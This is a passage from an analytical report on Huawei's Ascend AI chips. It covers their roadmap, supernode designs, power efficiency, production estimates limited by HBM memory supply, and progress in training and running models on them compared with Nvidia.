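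Huawei is introducing folded chips in phones first. Its 2026 Kirin phone processor is partly folded into two layers, and Huawei reports 54 percent higher density, 41 percent lower power use and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. Epoch interprets the roadmap to mean that the Ascend 950, 960, 970 and 980 will have a single layer of logic, and that the Ascend 990 will be the first folded Ascend chip, in 2030.

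The delay comes largely from the size of AI chips. In Epoch's example, two phone dies picked at random are both good about half the time (0.7 × 0.7), but two 800 mm² dies are both good less than 2 percent of the time. Huawei could avoid much of this waste by testing dies before bonding them, though it would still lose both dies whenever the bonding failed. Heat is another obstacle, because an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Phones also sell in the tens of millions, which gives Huawei's suppliers practice before they attempt the larger chip.

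Folding could also leave the chip short of data. The connections to memory sit along the edges of a die, so doubling the length of its sides quadruples the space for arithmetic but only doubles the space for connections. A second layer of logic makes this worse because it adds arithmetic but no edge. Huawei proposes bonding memory directly above or below the logic, so that data can enter across the whole surface.

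No Ascend chip will use LogicFolding for years, though Chinese news reports may give the impression that the 960 already benefits from it. Li credited the 960's early date to the "Tau law", a principle that Huawei promotes for its chip designs. As Epoch explains it, Tau scaling covers anything that cuts the time a system spends computing and moving data, including LogicFolding, better links and software.

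By then Nvidia will probably be stacking logic too. According to Epoch, its Feynman chip will reportedly do so in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. Two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as the single-layer Ascend chips of that time. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but Epoch thinks a folded chip would still use more power and cost more than a flat one made on such a process.

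### The Atlas 960E and the larger design

According to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*, Huawei's Xu believes that a single Ascend chip still lags behind Nvidia's, but that Huawei is competitive when it combines its chips into supernodes and clusters.

Huawei's newest supernode, the Atlas 960E, joins up to 4,096 chips. At full size it would do 8 EFLOPS at FP8 and 16 at FP4. Six or seven of Nvidia's Rubin racks, with 72 chips each, would match that. But Nvidia would have to link those racks through a slower network, while Huawei offers all 4,096 chips as one machine with a shared memory system.

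Connecting so many cabinets requires optical fibre. Most data centres convert electrical signals to light in plug-in modules at the edge of the equipment, and the signals weaken on the way there. Huawei's near-packaged optics (NPO) convert them a few centimetres from the chip, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. A rival design, co-packaged optics, puts the optical parts and the switch chip on the same base. This performs best, but a failed optical part usually can't be replaced by itself (王, 2026, *华为轮值董事长汪涛*). Huawei gives up some performance to keep its optical parts replaceable.

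Huawei's optical part, called Hi-ONE, carries 7.2 terabits a second. 5,500 of them replace 48,000 ordinary modules that carry 0.8 terabits a second each, with almost the same total capacity (39,600 terabits a second, compared with 38,400). Huawei says the change saves more than 550 kilowatts and doubles the time the system runs between faults. It puts availability at 99.8 percent, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year.

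The Atlas 960E is much smaller than the machine Huawei first planned for the 960. In 2025 Xu described an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets, covering 2,200 square metres. Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, reported that Huawei presented this machine at the 2026 conference. But the figures match Xu's 2025 speech, and Jin also wrote that the new optics join up to 4,000 processors in one SuperPoD. Huawei's September 2026 releases describe only the 4,096-chip version, so the larger one is best treated as a 2025 plan that Huawei has not renewed.

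The previous generation shrank in a similar way. Xu had promised an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips for the end of 2026, but the machine Huawei showed in July had 1,024, as 董 reported. Xinhua also gives 1,024 as the previous generation's maximum.

| System | Chips | FP8 speed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, as planned in 2025 | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS | Q4 2026 |
| Atlas 950, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 1 EFLOPS | being tested or in early use |
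| Atlas 960, as planned in 2025 | 15,488 | 30 EFLOPS | Q4 2027 |
| Atlas 960E, as announced in 2026 | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS | Q3 or Q4 2027 |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.3 EFLOPS | second half of 2026 |

The Atlas 960E would do as much arithmetic as Huawei had promised from the full Atlas 950 for the end of 2026, with half as many chips. It would do about a quarter as much as the original Atlas 960. Customers can connect several supernodes into a cluster, which makes this shortfall less important, but it still weakens the idea that the whole system is ahead of plan.

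Reports differ on when the liquid-cooled machine will go on sale. 董 relayed the fourth quarter of 2027 as the date, but 李 and 王 both gave the third quarter. If 李 and 王 are right, this flagship machine is one quarter ahead of the 2025 plan, while the chip is three quarters ahead.

### When linking more chips helps

Nvidia and Huawei build their fastest networks differently. In a rack of B300s, the network is non-blocking, which means each of the 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others even when all are sending at once. Each chip can send only about 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack, so programmers try to keep the heaviest communication inside it.

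Huawei's fast network connects far more chips than Nvidia's, but the speed between two chips can depend on how far apart they are. In the Atlas 950 design, as Epoch describes it, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks make a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins up to eight groups. Neighbouring chips have direct links, while data for a distant chip crosses several shared links, any of which may be congested. The 2 terabytes a second that Huawei advertises per 950 chip, counting both directions, is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the network. The rate between two distant chips could be much lower when many others are communicating.

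Such a network suits very large mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the model into sections called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Operators can spread the experts over hundreds of chips so that each chip stores and runs only a few, which makes up for each chip being less powerful. The chips then exchange huge numbers of very small messages, so the speed of each exchange matters more than how much data a link can carry. Huawei claims round trips as short as 2 microseconds for the Atlas 960, down from 3 for the machine it showed in July. The software still has to keep most of the traffic local, or waiting for data will use up the time saved on arithmetic.

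Huawei is marketing the Atlas 960E for models with 10 trillion parameters. At FP8, one copy of such a model takes up 10 terabytes, which would fit in 35 Ascend 960DTs or half a Rubin rack. There is little need for a 4,096-chip machine just to run one copy, although a service with very many users might need one. Training takes far more memory because the chips also store corrections and running averages for every parameter. At a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, it would take 160 terabytes, or about eight Rubin racks. Huawei could have an advantage in training because the whole job would stay inside one supernode.

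A larger supernode does little for a small model that fits on a few chips. It also helps less when every chip must exchange large amounts of data with every other chip, because that traffic fills the shared links.

Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the network's advertised speed remains when the whole supernode is busy. The supernode's bisection bandwidth (the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half) and pairwise bandwidth (the rate between any two chips) would both show this, but Epoch notes that Huawei publishes neither.

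### What it costs in electricity

Huawei has also not given a total power figure for the Atlas 960E. It says the system uses 550 kilowatts less than it would with conventional optics, or about 134 watts less per chip.

The best guide to the Ascend 960's energy efficiency is an older Huawei system. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip supernode used about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as an Nvidia rack of that time, and had 1.7 times the computing power. Nvidia's rack therefore did more than twice as much computing with the same amount of electricity.

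The new chips probably won't close that gap. Lockwood lists a 600-watt limit for Huawei's 950PR card, or about 2.6 trillion FP4 operations a second per watt, compared with nearly 10 trillion for Nvidia's B300. If the 960DT is no more efficient than the 950PR, which is plausible since SMIC makes both on the same process, each chip would use about 1.5 kilowatts and a full Atlas 960E more than 6 megawatts. The Rubin racks needed to match it would use about 1.3 megawatts. These are rough estimates, and a better design could reduce Huawei's figure considerably. But an operator replacing Nvidia chips with larger numbers of Ascends would probably need several times as much power.

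### Is the effective gap narrowing?

The investment bank Morgan Stanley thinks the effective gap between Huawei and Nvidia is narrowing. The effective gap is the difference in how much useful work their chips do, which depends partly on how much of the time the chips are busy. A better network can therefore raise output by cutting the time chips spend waiting for each other.

Huawei has published two figures that support this view. 李 quotes Yang Chaobin, a senior Huawei executive, as saying that UnifiedBus, Huawei's linking technology, raises utilisation in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20 to 35 percent, a 1.75-fold improvement. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into running the model. 财经网 reports a 2.75-fold improvement for a cluster of 4,096-chip supernodes compared with one of eight-chip servers. That figure comes from a simulation in Huawei's laboratory, and Huawei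 has not explained how the two figures relate.

Both comparisons are also with ordinary servers, not Nvidia's racks. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent utilisation when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s. Its cluster was smaller and so easier to keep busy, but the result suggests that 35 percent utilisation would bring Huawei closer to what Nvidia's customers already get.

Epoch addresses Morgan Stanley's argument, though not in direct response to it. It agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems and that good engineering could narrow the gap in practice, but it thinks there are too few results from real workloads to assume that this makes up for the weaker chips. For now, Epoch expects the practical gap to be wider than the specifications suggest, because Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier.

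A simple calculation supports Epoch's view of the size of the gap. Even if Nvidia's customers got only 35 percent of Rubin's peak speed and Huawei's got 100 percent of the 960DT's, each Rubin would still do about three times as much work as each 960DT. Better networks and software can bring Huawei closer, as Morgan Stanley expects, but Huawei would also have to make several times as many chips as Nvidia to match its total computing power.

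## How many Ascend chips can Huawei make?

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which together would have less than 4 percent of the computing power of all the chips Nvidia makes that year. Chinese customers would buy many more Ascend chips if Huawei could make them. The main limit on production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei has nearly used up the Korean HBM it stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, and Chinese factories have only begun to replace it.

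### A shortage that Huawei admits

Eric Xu told journalists in September 2026 that Ascend was far from meeting Chinese demand. Huxiu quotes him asking Huawei's suppliers to go 快一点、多产一点 ("a bit faster, make a bit more"). Huawei is holding back from a full expansion abroad for the same reason, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. The industry analyst Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, called this "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up".

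Prices support Xu's claim about demand, which Huawei has reason to exaggerate. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gave prices for complete cards, including the memory. The earlier 950DT price in the table is calculated from the new price and the size of the increase.

| Card | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
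| Ascend 950DT | roughly 170,000–210,000 yuan in July | above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) | 20–50% |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan in January | above 80,000 yuan | about 30% |
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan in January | above 110,000 yuan | about 20% |

Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Straits Times, reported that Huawei raised the 950DT's price more steeply, by 60 percent, and told customers that components were scarce. The two agencies may have compared prices from different dates or contracts, since Reuters' sources said the increase depended on the terms. Both reported asking prices for a card that Huawei had not yet supplied in volume.

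Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM. But the 950PR also became more expensive, and it probably uses a cheaper kind of memory, so HBM can't be the only part in short supply.

On 29 September, a journalist asked Richard Yu (Yu Chengdong), who runs Huawei's consumer business, how the company divides advanced chips between phones and AI. Yu answered that China's advanced manufacturing capacity could not keep up with demand, and that Ascend and phone chips needed the same capacity. He said Huawei had planned for both and had enough for its current phone shipments. He added that China still relied on older lithography machines while its own EUV machines were in development.

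### Dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea

Until recently, Huawei got some of these parts from companies outside mainland China. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, another Chinese chip company, according to Epoch AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei got more than 2 million Ascend dies this way, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 2.9 million. A later teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

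Chinese companies built up the memory stock in the last months of 2024, just before the HBM controls took effect. Epoch starts from about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each and works out how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

- It assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, which makes about 166 million GB.
- By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB. These contain 97 million GB.
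- Epoch assumes that one package in five failed during assembly and took its memory with it, so Huawei actually used about 122 million GB.
- That leaves about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses.

Epoch also thinks Huawei put smuggled memory into some of its 2025 chips, which saved enough of the stock for another 150,000 chips. On these assumptions, Huawei entered 2026 with enough memory for 430,000 910Cs and will have none left by the end of the year.

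These memory stacks are mostly HBM2E, an older generation, and are too small and slow for the 950DT, so Huawei couldn't have saved them for its newer chips. Once the stacks run out, Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM and chips designed to work without HBM.

### Counting chips by their memory

Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output by working out how much memory Huawei can get from each source and which chip that memory fits. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents. At FP8, each 950 counts as roughly half an H100. The 910C has no FP8 mode, so Epoch compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's, which makes a 910C worth about 0.79 of an H100. The last column applies these ratios to Epoch's median estimates.

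| Memory source | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled Korean HBM | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT (96 GB) | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | 950DT (96 GB) | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

Stockpiled and smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supports more than 40 percent of the computing power Huawei adds in 2026. HBM made in China, by CXMT and its smaller rival XMC, supports about 14 percent.

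Epoch's median estimate for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's are on average between six and seven times as powerful, so Nvidia produces about 26 times as much total computing power. Even at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favourable to Huawei, Huawei produces only 6 percent as much as Nvidia.

Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, and the evidence for them is fairly thin. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei planned to ship 750,000. In September, Xu called the chip's supply "not very big", which is hard to reconcile with that number unless most of the year's chips come in the last few months. Epoch inferred the type of memory from the 950PR's bandwidth, which is half the 910C's, and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

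The estimate for 950DTs with Chinese memory depends heavily on timing. Epoch took SemiAnalysis's forecasts of how many wafers CXMT would devote to HBM, treated them as the rate reached at the end of each year, and allowed five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. If CXMT had expanded early in the year, Huawei could have made several hundred thousand more 950DTs.

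### Other estimates

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch's total. For 2025, IDC counted 4 million cards in China, and Huawei's 20 percent share comes to 800,000, the same as Epoch's estimate.

Other figures are lower. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. The 910C and the 950 each have two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for about 800,000 chips. Huawei may have raised its plans since then.

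Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the lowest estimate. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, a quarter of what Epoch and IDC later estimated. Kessler was describing production capacity and may have left out the dies that TSMC had already made. If so, that stockpile would explain much of the difference, which should shrink as Huawei uses up the dies.

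### Whether SMIC or memory runs out first

Epoch assumes memory will limit Ascend production through 2028. If packaging or SMIC's dies ran short first, Huawei would make fewer chips than Epoch predicts.

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes its yield, the share of chips that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the 910C's yield was close to 40 percent, about twice what it had been a year earlier.

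Making the 1.07 million 950-series chips in Epoch's estimate would take roughly 3,600 SMIC wafers a month. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm², the size used in the 950. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about 35 percent of them would have no defects. That leaves about 50 good dies per wafer, enough for 25 chips at two dies each.

The same wafer would hold about 320 good phone processors, so 40 million phones a year would take more than 10,000 wafers a month. If Huawei moved a tenth of those wafers to Ascend, it would have dies for about 300,000 more AI chips a year. Real defect rates could be quite different, and SMIC has other customers. But on these numbers Huawei could get more dies by making fewer phones, and it has no similar source of extra HBM. Memory is therefore probably the tighter limit, though Yu is right that phones and AI chips compete for the same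 factories.

The old TSMC dies were especially valuable because the 910C is hard for SMIC to make. Its dies are much larger than the 950's, and by the same calculation a wafer would provide only seven 910C chips. The reported 40 percent yield suggests that Huawei gets more than that, probably because it can still use many dies that have a few faulty cores.

Memory may not remain the limit on production. Epoch notes that Huawei could design chips with less memory per unit of computing power, but these would need more silicon, so SMIC's wafer supply could become the bottleneck.

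### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT already earns a tenth of the world's revenue from DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. HBM, which is made of stacked layers of DRAM, is harder to make because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer had an 86 percent chance of surviving, about 30 percent of 8-layer stacks would work but only 16 percent of 12-layer ones. This probably explains why Huawei lists two versions of the 950DT. Each has four stacks, and Epoch thinks the 96 GB version uses 8-layer stacks, which CXMT could make, while the 144 GB version needs 12-layer ones.

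Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026) reported that CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300, within two months. Its sources put the yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader. One source expected CXMT's memory to cost more than its foreign rivals', and one said that it performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory to expand.

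The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun production in small quantities. By early December there were two newer yield estimates, both in 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. Morgan Stanley believed that mass production had started in November with a yield of about 40 percent. Nomura, a Japanese bank, put the yield at about 25 percent after final testing. The estimates may refer to different stages of production, since some stacks that survive assembly fail the final test. At a 40 percent yield, CXMT would get 60 percent more usable memory from each wafer than at 25 percent.

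Low yields are normal at this stage. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of 10 to 20 percent. Some in the Chinese industry expect CXMT to reach 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027.

CXMT also needs more wafers and more factories to stack them. SemiAnalysis expected it to start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and to reach 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. But a 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year, according to 장. China is trying to expand while facing restrictions on imports of critical equipment, according to Hess (2026) in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*.

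Huawei won't get all of CXMT's HBM. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon have also been testing it. Epoch assumes Huawei's share falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

The late start also casts some doubt on Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips for 2026. If a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, little of the HBM3E from November can reach customers before spring 2027. The 950DTs that Huawei finishes in 2026 would have to use older Chinese HBM3 or foreign memory.

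Even if Epoch is right, supply is small compared with demand. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, half of Epoch's estimated total. If DeepSeek wanted the 144 GB version, its order would use all the Chinese HBM that Epoch expects Huawei to get for the year.

### Smuggled memory

Huawei's newest chip, the 960DT, may depend on foreign memory even more than the 950DT does. In November 2026, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Huawei had told some customers the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. According to the report, Huawei had also asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

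The 960DT's specifications make this plausible. Huawei hasn't published the number of stacks, but eight of the 36 GB HBM3E stacks that Nvidia uses in the B300 would provide its 288 GB of memory and, at HBM3E's top speed of about 1.2 TB/s each, its promised 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Eight HBM3 stacks, at about 0.8 TB/s each, would reach only about 6.6 TB/s. If CXMT's HBM3E does perform more like HBM3, Huawei would have to slow the 960DT down, use more stacks or get better memory elsewhere.

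The Information described one smuggling route that uses a gap in the American rule. The rule bars sales of HBM by itself to China, but the restrictions on a finished package depend on the power of its processor. One smuggler designs processors too weak to be useful in data centres and has packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Korean HBM to them. The packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and cars. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp on the way.

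It is hard to tell how much memory arrives this way. TechRadar pointed out that the account relied on anonymous dealers and cited no seizures or shipment volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

Epoch made its own estimate indirectly, by treating unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, as income from smuggling. Analysts suspect both companies of selling HBM to China. Epoch then assumed that the memory sold for $15 per GB and that 80 percent of it went to Huawei. It calls the result "highly speculative".

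Recent prices suggest the estimate may be too high for late 2026. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E unit now cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Epoch's figure of $15 per GB puts a 24 GB stack at $360, which fits the old price. At the new price, the same money buys roughly a tenth as much memory. Distributors may have raised their own prices by less, since middlemen take a share, but higher revenue no longer necessarily means more smuggled memory.

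Using smuggled memory also makes a chip expensive. Eight stacks at $4,000 each would cost $32,000, not much less than Huawei now asks for an entire 950DT card. Micron said in June 2026 that it expected memory to remain scarce beyond 2027, so prices may stay high.

### Output in 2028 and 2030

Epoch estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would then be only slightly higher than its total for 2026, so two years of growth in Chinese HBM would do little more than replace the Korean stockpile and the chips without HBM. Huawei could exceed this estimate by continuing to make chips like the 950PR, which the 2028 figure excludes.

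Epoch splits Nvidia's lead over this Chinese-memory output into two parts, which multiply to give the total:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per GB of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total lead in computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei's memory supply grows quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia gets more and more computing power from each gigabyte, so the per-chip gap becomes a bigger part of Huawei's problem. Nvidia's lead is smaller in total memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. Epoch forecasts that this lead will fall from about 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028.

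The 2028 figures are uncertain, partly because Nvidia may cut the memory in its chips. Even so, Epoch finds a more than 20-fold gap at the extremes of its ranges.

Even large-scale smuggling would not close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch calls that much smuggling implausible because the HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per GB. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted, it would cost seven to eleven times as much.

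By 2030, Chinese memory factories could do more to raise Huawei's output. Epoch's optimistic scenario assumes they start 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is due to make in 2028. Some analysts expect 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to roughly 8 to 13 million. The 2030 estimate is much rougher than Epoch's estimate for 2026, partly because Epoch had to guess the Ascend 980's specifications.

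### Would an earlier 960DT add computing power?

Epoch made these estimates before Huawei brought the 960DT forward to early 2027. As long as memory limits production, a faster chip will raise Huawei's total computing power only if it provides more computing power per gigabyte of memory.

Suppose Huawei could put the Chinese HBM that Epoch allots to the 950DT in 2026 into either chip. The amount is:

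240,000 chips × 96 GB = about 23 million GB

If each 960DT has the 288 GB that HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) lists for the Ascend 960, this would be enough for 80,000 chips. The table compares them with the two versions of the 950DT.

| Chip | Number of chips | Total FP4 speed | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT with 96 GB | 240,000 | 480,000 PFLOPS | 960,000 TB/s |
| 950DT with 144 GB | 160,000 | 320,000 PFLOPS | 640,000 TB/s |
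| 960DT with 288 GB | 80,000 | 320,000 PFLOPS | 768,000 TB/s |

With the same amount of memory, Huawei would lose a third of its total FP4 speed by switching from the 96 GB version to the 960DT. Switching from the 144 GB version would leave the total unchanged, because the 960DT has twice the speed and twice the memory. Customers would still have reasons to prefer the new chip. They would need half as many chips to hold a large model as with the 144 GB version, and would get 20 percent more bandwidth from the same amount of memory.

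The calculation assumes that the same memory works in all three chips, that Huawei gives every 960DT the maximum amount of memory, and that assembly wastes the same share of memory for each chip. The 960DT probably needs faster memory stacks, and a failure in its larger package would waste more of them, both of which would make it look worse.

The 960DT would compare better with the 950DT if it had less memory per chip. With 192 GB per chip, Huawei could build 120,000 960DTs and match the 480,000 PFLOPS of the 96 GB 950DTs. With 244 GB per chip, as Huawei's supernode total implies, the same total memory would support about 378,000 PFLOPS. Better networks and software could also help the chips do more useful work without raising these peak speeds.

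If SMIC's dies were the limit instead, the 960DT would probably still add little to total computing power, since Huawei is likely to double the chip's speed by using about twice as much silicon. A larger supply of the scarce part would raise the total with either the 960DT or the 950DT.

The 960PR could add more than the 960DT. It is due to be twice as fast at FP4. If it used cheaper memory, as the 950PR probably does, Huawei could make it without using any of its HBM supply. But Epoch saw no sign of this in the 2025 roadmap's memory specifications, and Huawei has brought the 960PR forward by only one quarter.

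## Could the Ascend 960 change the AI race from early 2027?

The Ascend 960DT probably won't change the AI race in early 2027. If the chip is ready in the first quarter, the first large model trained on it might appear in late 2027, but 2028 is more likely. The chip could matter sooner for running trained models, which is the main use of Ascend chips today.

### What "reshaping the race" could mean

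The technology site New Atlas made the boldest claim about the new date. In *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*, Thompson (2026) dated the effect on the AI race to "as early as January" and suggested that the chip could free China's AI development from American restrictions. ABC News quoted George Chen of The Asia Group on the speed of the upgrade. He gave no date for any effect but said that "no one can be certain of holding the lead forever".

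There is a reasonable argument that the Ascend 960 could change the AI race. On paper, the 960DT matches the arithmetic speed of the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Washington licenses for China, and Huawei doesn't need a licence to sell its own chip there. Chinese laboratories also badly need more chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that in December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model a score of 50 out of 100 and said the biggest constraint had been limited computing power.

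Whether the chip could change the race depends on what the race is for:

- **The best model.** This depends on research and on training, which needs very large clusters that run reliably for months.
- **The most computing power.** This depends on how many chips a country has and how fast they are.
- **The widest use.** This depends on how many people and companies choose a country's models, and on having enough chips to serve them cheaply.

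### Running models on Ascend

Chinese companies have made the most progress with Ascend in inference. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run its models at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. Guo Ping, chair of Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in September that the company wanted Ascend to be able to run every AI model in the world.

On 1 December DeepSeek published figures from a service already running on the new Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that the chips were handling a substantial part of the traffic for the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model. Over two hours, the average request had about 98,000 input tokens. Half of the requests received their first output token within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, much faster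 than anyone can read.

Most of the input came from a cache, which shortened the first-token time. A 950 would take much longer to process 98,000 new tokens. When a user continues a long conversation, the service can reuse stored results for the earlier part and process only the new text. Caching is normal in commercial services, so the figures are still good evidence that Ascend chips can run such a service.

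The service also appears to earn a lot from each chip. Chi and Xu estimate revenue of about 118 yuan per card per hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. At that rate, a card in constant use would bring in 250,000 yuan, roughly Huawei's asking price for a 950DT, in about three months. DeepSeek also has to pay for servers, buildings and staff, and no service is fully busy all the time. But with revenue this high, customers can afford expensive Ascend chips.

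### Training models on Ascend

Training has gone less well. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but according to Epoch AI, they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In August 2025, the Financial Times attributed the failure to unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software.

If one server fails during inference, the operator can send its users to another. During training, all the chips work in step, so one slow or faulty chip holds up the rest, and a small numerical error can spread through the whole model.

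As late as June 2026, Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The leap in the headline was the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. In post-training, a laboratory trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The Shenzhen government said the work took a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training of this kind usually takes a small fraction of the computing power of pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text.

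By then some laboratories had begun to pretrain on Chinese chips as well. Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that a growing number were experimenting with this. Huawei itself had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The table lists more recent examples from other companies.

| Model | Company | Chips | Stage completed on Chinese chips |
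|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 50,000 Chinese cards, maker not named | full training, June 2026 |
| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | Chinese chips, maker not named | pretraining |
| Xing4.0-29B | China Telecom | Ascend | full training |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | full training, released December 2026 |

The best-documented case is the 285-billion-parameter model in China Telecom's Xing 4 series. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by the company's engineers, describes the model, and in November the company livestreamed the status of the training cluster for three days. This is strong evidence that Ascend chips can now complete a long pretraining run, which DeepSeek could not do with them when training R2.

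The run was fairly small by international standards. Its 8,192 chips had the peak speed of about 6,500 H100s, while Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for Llama 3, which it released in 2024. Meituan's cluster may have been much larger, but Chi and Xu don't identify its chips, so it isn't evidence about Ascend. ByteDance's Seed-OSS is a series of open models, separate from the company's flagship.

DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), citing the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, reported in November that DeepSeek intended to use Ascend for its next main model, V5. If DeepSeek completes V5 this way, one of China's leading laboratories will have trained its best model on Huawei's chips. Unnamed industry sources described the plan, and DeepSeek could still go back to Nvidia, as it did with R2.

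### What CANN lacks

Researchers usually describe a model in Python with a framework such as PyTorch or Huawei's MindSpore. On an Ascend chip, the framework runs kernels from Huawei's CANN software, which are small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Other parts of CANN move data between chips and translate programs into instructions the processor can execute.

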